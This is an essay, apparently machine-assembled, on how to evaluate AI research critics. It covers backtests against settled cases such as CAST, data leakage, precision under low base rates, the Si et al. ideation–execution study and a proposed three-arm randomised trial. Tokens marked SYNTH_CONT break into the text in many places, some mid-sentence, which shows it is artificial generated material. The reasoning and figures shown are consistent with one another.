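> Doctors should not treat symptom-free patients until a placebo-controlled trial has counted deaths, because earlier trials of similar drugs showed no significant effect on survival.

> *Emptied.* The important relationship between suppression and survival deserves a more rigorous and comprehensive treatment before these promising findings inform clinical practice.

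A good metric would score the first two alike and the third much lower. Amirshahi and colleagues tested only whether the first two score alike, because all their rewordings kept the meaning.

Other automatic scores depend on matching an AI reviewer's points to those of human experts, and the matching can also go wrong. In a pilot for The Unjournal, GPT-5 Pro reported a 90 percent match between two criticisms of a paper on expert forecasts. The human evaluation had found a unit conversion error, while the AI reviewer had complained about the wording of a question, a problem the paper's authors had already acknowledged. Both points concerned the cost of materials, which may be why GPT-5 Pro treated them as nearly the same.

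A different approach is to look for visible signs of good practice, such as whether the researchers registered their plan in advance and whether the result holds up under other reasonable analyses or in a repeat of the study. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, examined 23 papers that connected such signals with research quality. Hullman accepts using AI for basic checks, such as whether the citations exist and whether the code produces the reported numbers. But Hullman objects to treating the other signals as general measures of scientific value, which nobody has adequately justified.

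For example, false findings can replicate, even though people often treat successful replication as a sign that a finding is true. Hullman cites simulations in which false effects replicated often because the measurements contained large errors. Replication wouldn't have exposed the problem with the heart-drug pilot either. The drugs did suppress extra beats, and a repeat of the study would probably have found the same thing. A reviewer that looked only for these signals would have had no reason to mention deaths.

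Hullman proposes that anyone who uses a signal should say which decision it is meant to improve. The value of the signal is then:

value = expected result of the best decision with the signal − expected result of the best decision without it

Hullman tried this on a model fitted to psychology studies. Knowing whether a result was statistically significant, or whether it had replicated, improved decisions that depended on how strong the effect was compared with the noise, but neither improved decisions about whether the reported direction of the effect was right.

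The same test applies to framework challenges. A challenge that scores high for depth has no value to the reading-app company if the company would make the same decision without it. Using the formula means judging how good and how likely each possible result would be, which is hard for an untested assumption. Hullman acknowledges that people will still dispute these choices, but at least the choices will be explicit.

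### Going back to old cases

A backtest uses cases that later evidence has settled, so it doesn't depend on insiders' judgment. The evaluators pick a date, give the AI reviewer only what researchers knew then, and see whether it challenges the assumption that later proved wrong.

They also need matched cases in which the assumption held, because otherwise a critic that challenged every assumption would get a perfect score. A reasonable match for the suppression hypothesis would be the idea that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, which trials supported. In both cases, doctors treat a measurement in people who may feel well, in the hope of preventing serious harm later. A critic that raised the same objection to both would only be applying a general objection to surrogate end points.

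Evaluators could learn more from each case by asking the critic how likely an assumption is to be false, instead of asking for a yes or no. A doubt can be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong, so it would be unfair to count every challenge to an assumption that holds up as a mistake. If a critic gives many assumptions a 30 percent chance of being false, about three in ten of them should later fail.

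The main difficulty is leakage, meaning that the critic's training data already includes the outcome. Any current LLM has been trained on accounts of CAST, probably many of them. Moussa and colleagues stopped their literature search at each paper's publication date, which keeps later papers out of the search results but not out of the training data. Changing the drugs' names wouldn't help much, since few other studies involve suppressing extra beats in heart-attack survivors.

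Evaluators can at least test how much a model remembers. In a comment on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, somebody who had built a similar benchmark described giving a model only a paper's title and author list and asking for as many details as possible. Evaluators can put the same question to a model trained before the paper appeared, to see how much can be guessed. If the newer model does much better, it probably remembers the paper, and the evaluators should drop the case. But the test can miss details that a model remembers but doesn't produce when asked, and a model may remember how a dispute ended without remembering any one paper.

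The people who prepare the cases can leak the outcome too. Someone who knows about CAST will naturally include the earlier trials that counted deaths and leave out 50 routine papers on dosage. The critic then gets a file in which the important evidence is easy to find. A fixed search rule, such as taking every paper that a 1985 database lists under certain terms, would prevent much of this.

Developers could also train a model only on text from before the chosen date. Such a model can't remember the outcome as long as the texts are dated correctly, but an old book with a new introduction could still reveal it. A bigger drawback is that the model would probably be weaker than current ones, because it would have much less text to learn from. If it missed the suppression assumption, that might simply be because it wasn't very capable, but finding the assumption without hindsight would be impressive.

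Training a model only on earlier text also removes knowledge that a current model can legitimately use. Doctors and statisticians learned from CAST to be wary of surrogate end points in general. A current model has been trained on what they wrote, so it may be better at criticising a new drug study. That is an advantage if the question is whether the model is useful now, but it also means that success on the heart-drug pilot wouldn't show that the model could have raised the doubt in the 1980s.

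The cleanest option is for evaluators to record an AI reviewer's challenges to studies in progress, seal them, and open them when the results arrive. This removes leakage, but overturning a framework can take many years, and by then the AI reviewer will be obsolete. The Unjournal plans a similar test for ratings, using papers that enter its process after the models were trained.

### How many challenges would be right

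A matched backtest can make a critic look much better than it would in use, because half of the test cases contain a false assumption. In real research, the share is probably much lower.

In an invented example, 10 of 200 proposals rest on a false assumption. An AI critic flags 6 of those 10, and also flags 20 percent of the sound proposals.

| | False assumption | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
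| Flagged | 6 | 38 | 44 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 152 | 156 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Only 6 of the 44 flags are right, or 14 percent. In a backtest with 10 false assumptions and 10 sound ones, the same critic would flag 6 of the false ones and 2 of the sound ones, so 75 percent of its flags would be right. The percentage is higher only because a larger share of the assumptions in the backtest are false. Anyone who publishes a backtest should therefore report the critic's rate of false alarms, so that readers can work out its precision for their own proposals.

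To improve precision, it helps more to reduce false alarms than to find more of the false assumptions:

| Critic | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| Original | 14% |
| Finds all 10 false assumptions, with the same false alarms | 21% |
| Finds 6, with false alarms cut from 20% to 5% of sound proposals | 39% |

This happens because there are 19 sound proposals for every one that rests on a false assumption, so a small fraction of the sound proposals can easily outnumber most of the flawed ones.

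A precision of 14 percent can be good enough, depending on how much work it takes to check each flag. With 6 correct flags out of 44, researchers have to check about seven flags for each false assumption they find. That is time well spent if a check takes a week and a project built on a false assumption wastes two years, but impractical if each check requires a large clinical trial. GiveWell's figure of 33 minutes per useful critique excludes this checking, so we can't use it to determine whether the checking would be worthwhile for a charity.

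The calculation also assumes that researchers will keep checking the critic's flags. A researcher who has followed up six bad flags in a row may ignore the seventh. With the critic that raises fewer false alarms, researchers make only two or three checks per discovery, so they are more likely to keep reading its reviews. That may matter more than the hours saved.

### Waiting for the results

The most convincing evidence would come from carrying out the research. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some written by human experts and some by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the finished projects, and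 the team compared these scores with those reviewers had given the ideas before the projects began.

| Average score out of 10 | On paper | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas higher than the human ideas as proposals, but the AI ideas lost that lead once somebody tried them. Their average scores were then lower than those of the human ideas, although this difference wasn't statistically significant when each idea counted once. Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and that difference was significant on all four measures that both sets of reviewers used. Proposal scores were mostly only weakly related to scores after the ideas were tried, which is another reason to be careful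 with expert ratings of proposals, including those in TASTE.

The reviewers' comments help explain the change. When they had only the idea, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Once they had results, they noticed missing comparisons, high costs and unsuitable measures. For example, one AI idea was to ask native speakers from different cultures to rate a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM as the judge instead, to save time and money. A reviewer objected that without human ratings it was hard to know whether the answers had become more culturally appropriate.

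Nobody could have made that challenge to the measure from the original proposal, which had a better one. Changes like this affected 6 of the 24 AI ideas, but removing those six didn't alter the main findings. The changes also show that an AI reviewer that reads only the plan will miss assumptions researchers introduce later, when they run short of time.

Si and colleagues tested ideas, but evaluators could use the same method to test criticisms. An important weakness here is that the final scores still came from experts in the field, who could share a false assumption about, say, which benchmarks measure anything useful. The experiments also had to fit into three months. For the heart-drug pilot, the equivalent would have been to ask cardiologists what they thought of the finished pilot, and they might well have been pleased with it, but it was counting deaths that settled the question.

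Citations are a kind of later result that is easier to collect. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes a benchmark called TastyBench, which ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations and tests whether models can predict the ranking. The ranking needs no expert raters. Citation speed may be a decent measure of how much a paper helped other researchers, but it is a poor measure for framework challenges, because a paper can gather citations quickly when a whole field shares its mistake.

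### A trial with three arms

A randomised trial could test the claim directly. The organisers would recruit research teams that have a plan but haven't started work, and ask each team to write down its core decisions, such as its main measure, its comparison group and whether to go ahead at all. They would then randomly assign the teams to three arms:

- No criticism.
- Five comments from an AI reviewer that checks for errors.
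- Five comments from an AI reviewer that makes framework challenges.

The same model should write both sets of comments, at about the same length. Before the teams see them, somebody should check that each comment is the kind meant for its arm, or the two arms could get much the same criticism. The organisers should describe both as "an AI review", so that the teams don't know which kind they are expected to find more useful.

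Teams change their plans anyway, so without the arm that receives no criticism, the organisers couldn't tell whether either kind of review had any effect. In practice a team would probably want both kinds, but it would then get twice as many comments, which would make the result harder to interpret.

The first outcome is whether a team changes a core decision. Suppose that 10 percent do so after error-checking and 25 percent after framework challenges. The usual requirements are an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the trial's power) and a 5 percent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of teams needed in each arm is then roughly:

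(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.10)² ≈ 97

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from 80 percent power. A slightly more careful formula gives 100 teams per arm, or 300 in total. If framework challenges raised the rate only to 15 percent, the trial would need about 690 teams per arm.

A trial that stopped there would measure how persuasive the challenges are. Teams can abandon a good plan because of a confident but empty objection, and that counts as a changed decision too. In this invented result, the framework arm has far more changes and does worse:

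| Out of 100 teams | Changed a core decision | For the better | For the worse | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-checking | 10 | 8 | 2 | +6 |
| Framework challenge | 25 | 10 | 15 | −5 |

Judges have to assess each change to a plan later, when there are results. They could read the original and revised plans side by side, in random order, without knowing which came first or which arm the team was in. At least some judges should come from outside the field. They should also look at the teams that changed nothing, because the critic has also failed if a team keeps a false assumption after the review.

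Each team carries out only one version of its plan, so nobody sees how the other would have turned out. For short projects, though not for a ten-year medical trial, the organisers could pay other researchers to carry out both versions. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for each completed project, or about $2,660 for 103 hours of work. At that price, running both versions of all 35 changed plans in the table would cost about $186,000, plus computing. That is a lot for one study, but small compared with what a funder could waste on projects with a false assumption.

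Judging the changes also affects how many teams the trial needs. If only 5 percent of plans rest on a false assumption, an arm of 100 teams contains about five such plans, and even an excellent critic can correct only that many. The next table assumes that framework challenges lead teams to correct 60 percent of false assumptions and error-checking leads them to correct 20 percent.

| Share of plans with a false assumption | Teams that correct one after error-checking | Teams that correct one after a framework challenge | Teams needed per arm |
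|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% | About 770 |
| 30% | 6% | 18% | About 115 |

A trial with 100 teams per arm could therefore be large enough to show that framework challenges change decisions but much too small to show that they correct false assumptions. Some changes, such as adding a cheap comprehension test to the reading-app study, are worthwhile even if the assumption turns out to be true, so the judges should record those separately. Teams will also drop out. Of the 66 people who joined the study by Si and colleagues, 43 finished. At that dropout rate, the organisers would need to recruit about 154 teams per arm to end up with 100.

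Some existing studies have parts of this design. Si and colleagues used random assignment, blind reviewers and real results, but compared ideas instead of criticisms. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, groups chose a job candidate and the right choice was known, but GPT-5 offered several kinds of help at once. The Unjournal proposes trials in which human evaluators work with an AI system, and would have people label the AI's false criticisms.

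The organisers can make the trial smaller by choosing plans that are more likely to contain a false assumption. They won't know which assumptions are false, but they can look for fields where promising early results often fail in larger studies, such as drug development. Drug companies often run a small trial that measures a surrogate, then a large one that measures what happens to patients. The large trial would test the assumption whether or not anybody had challenged it, so the organisers wouldn't have to pay for that test. The heart-drug pilot and CAST were such a pair, and a critic's sealed comments on the pilot could have been checked against CAST's results about three years later.
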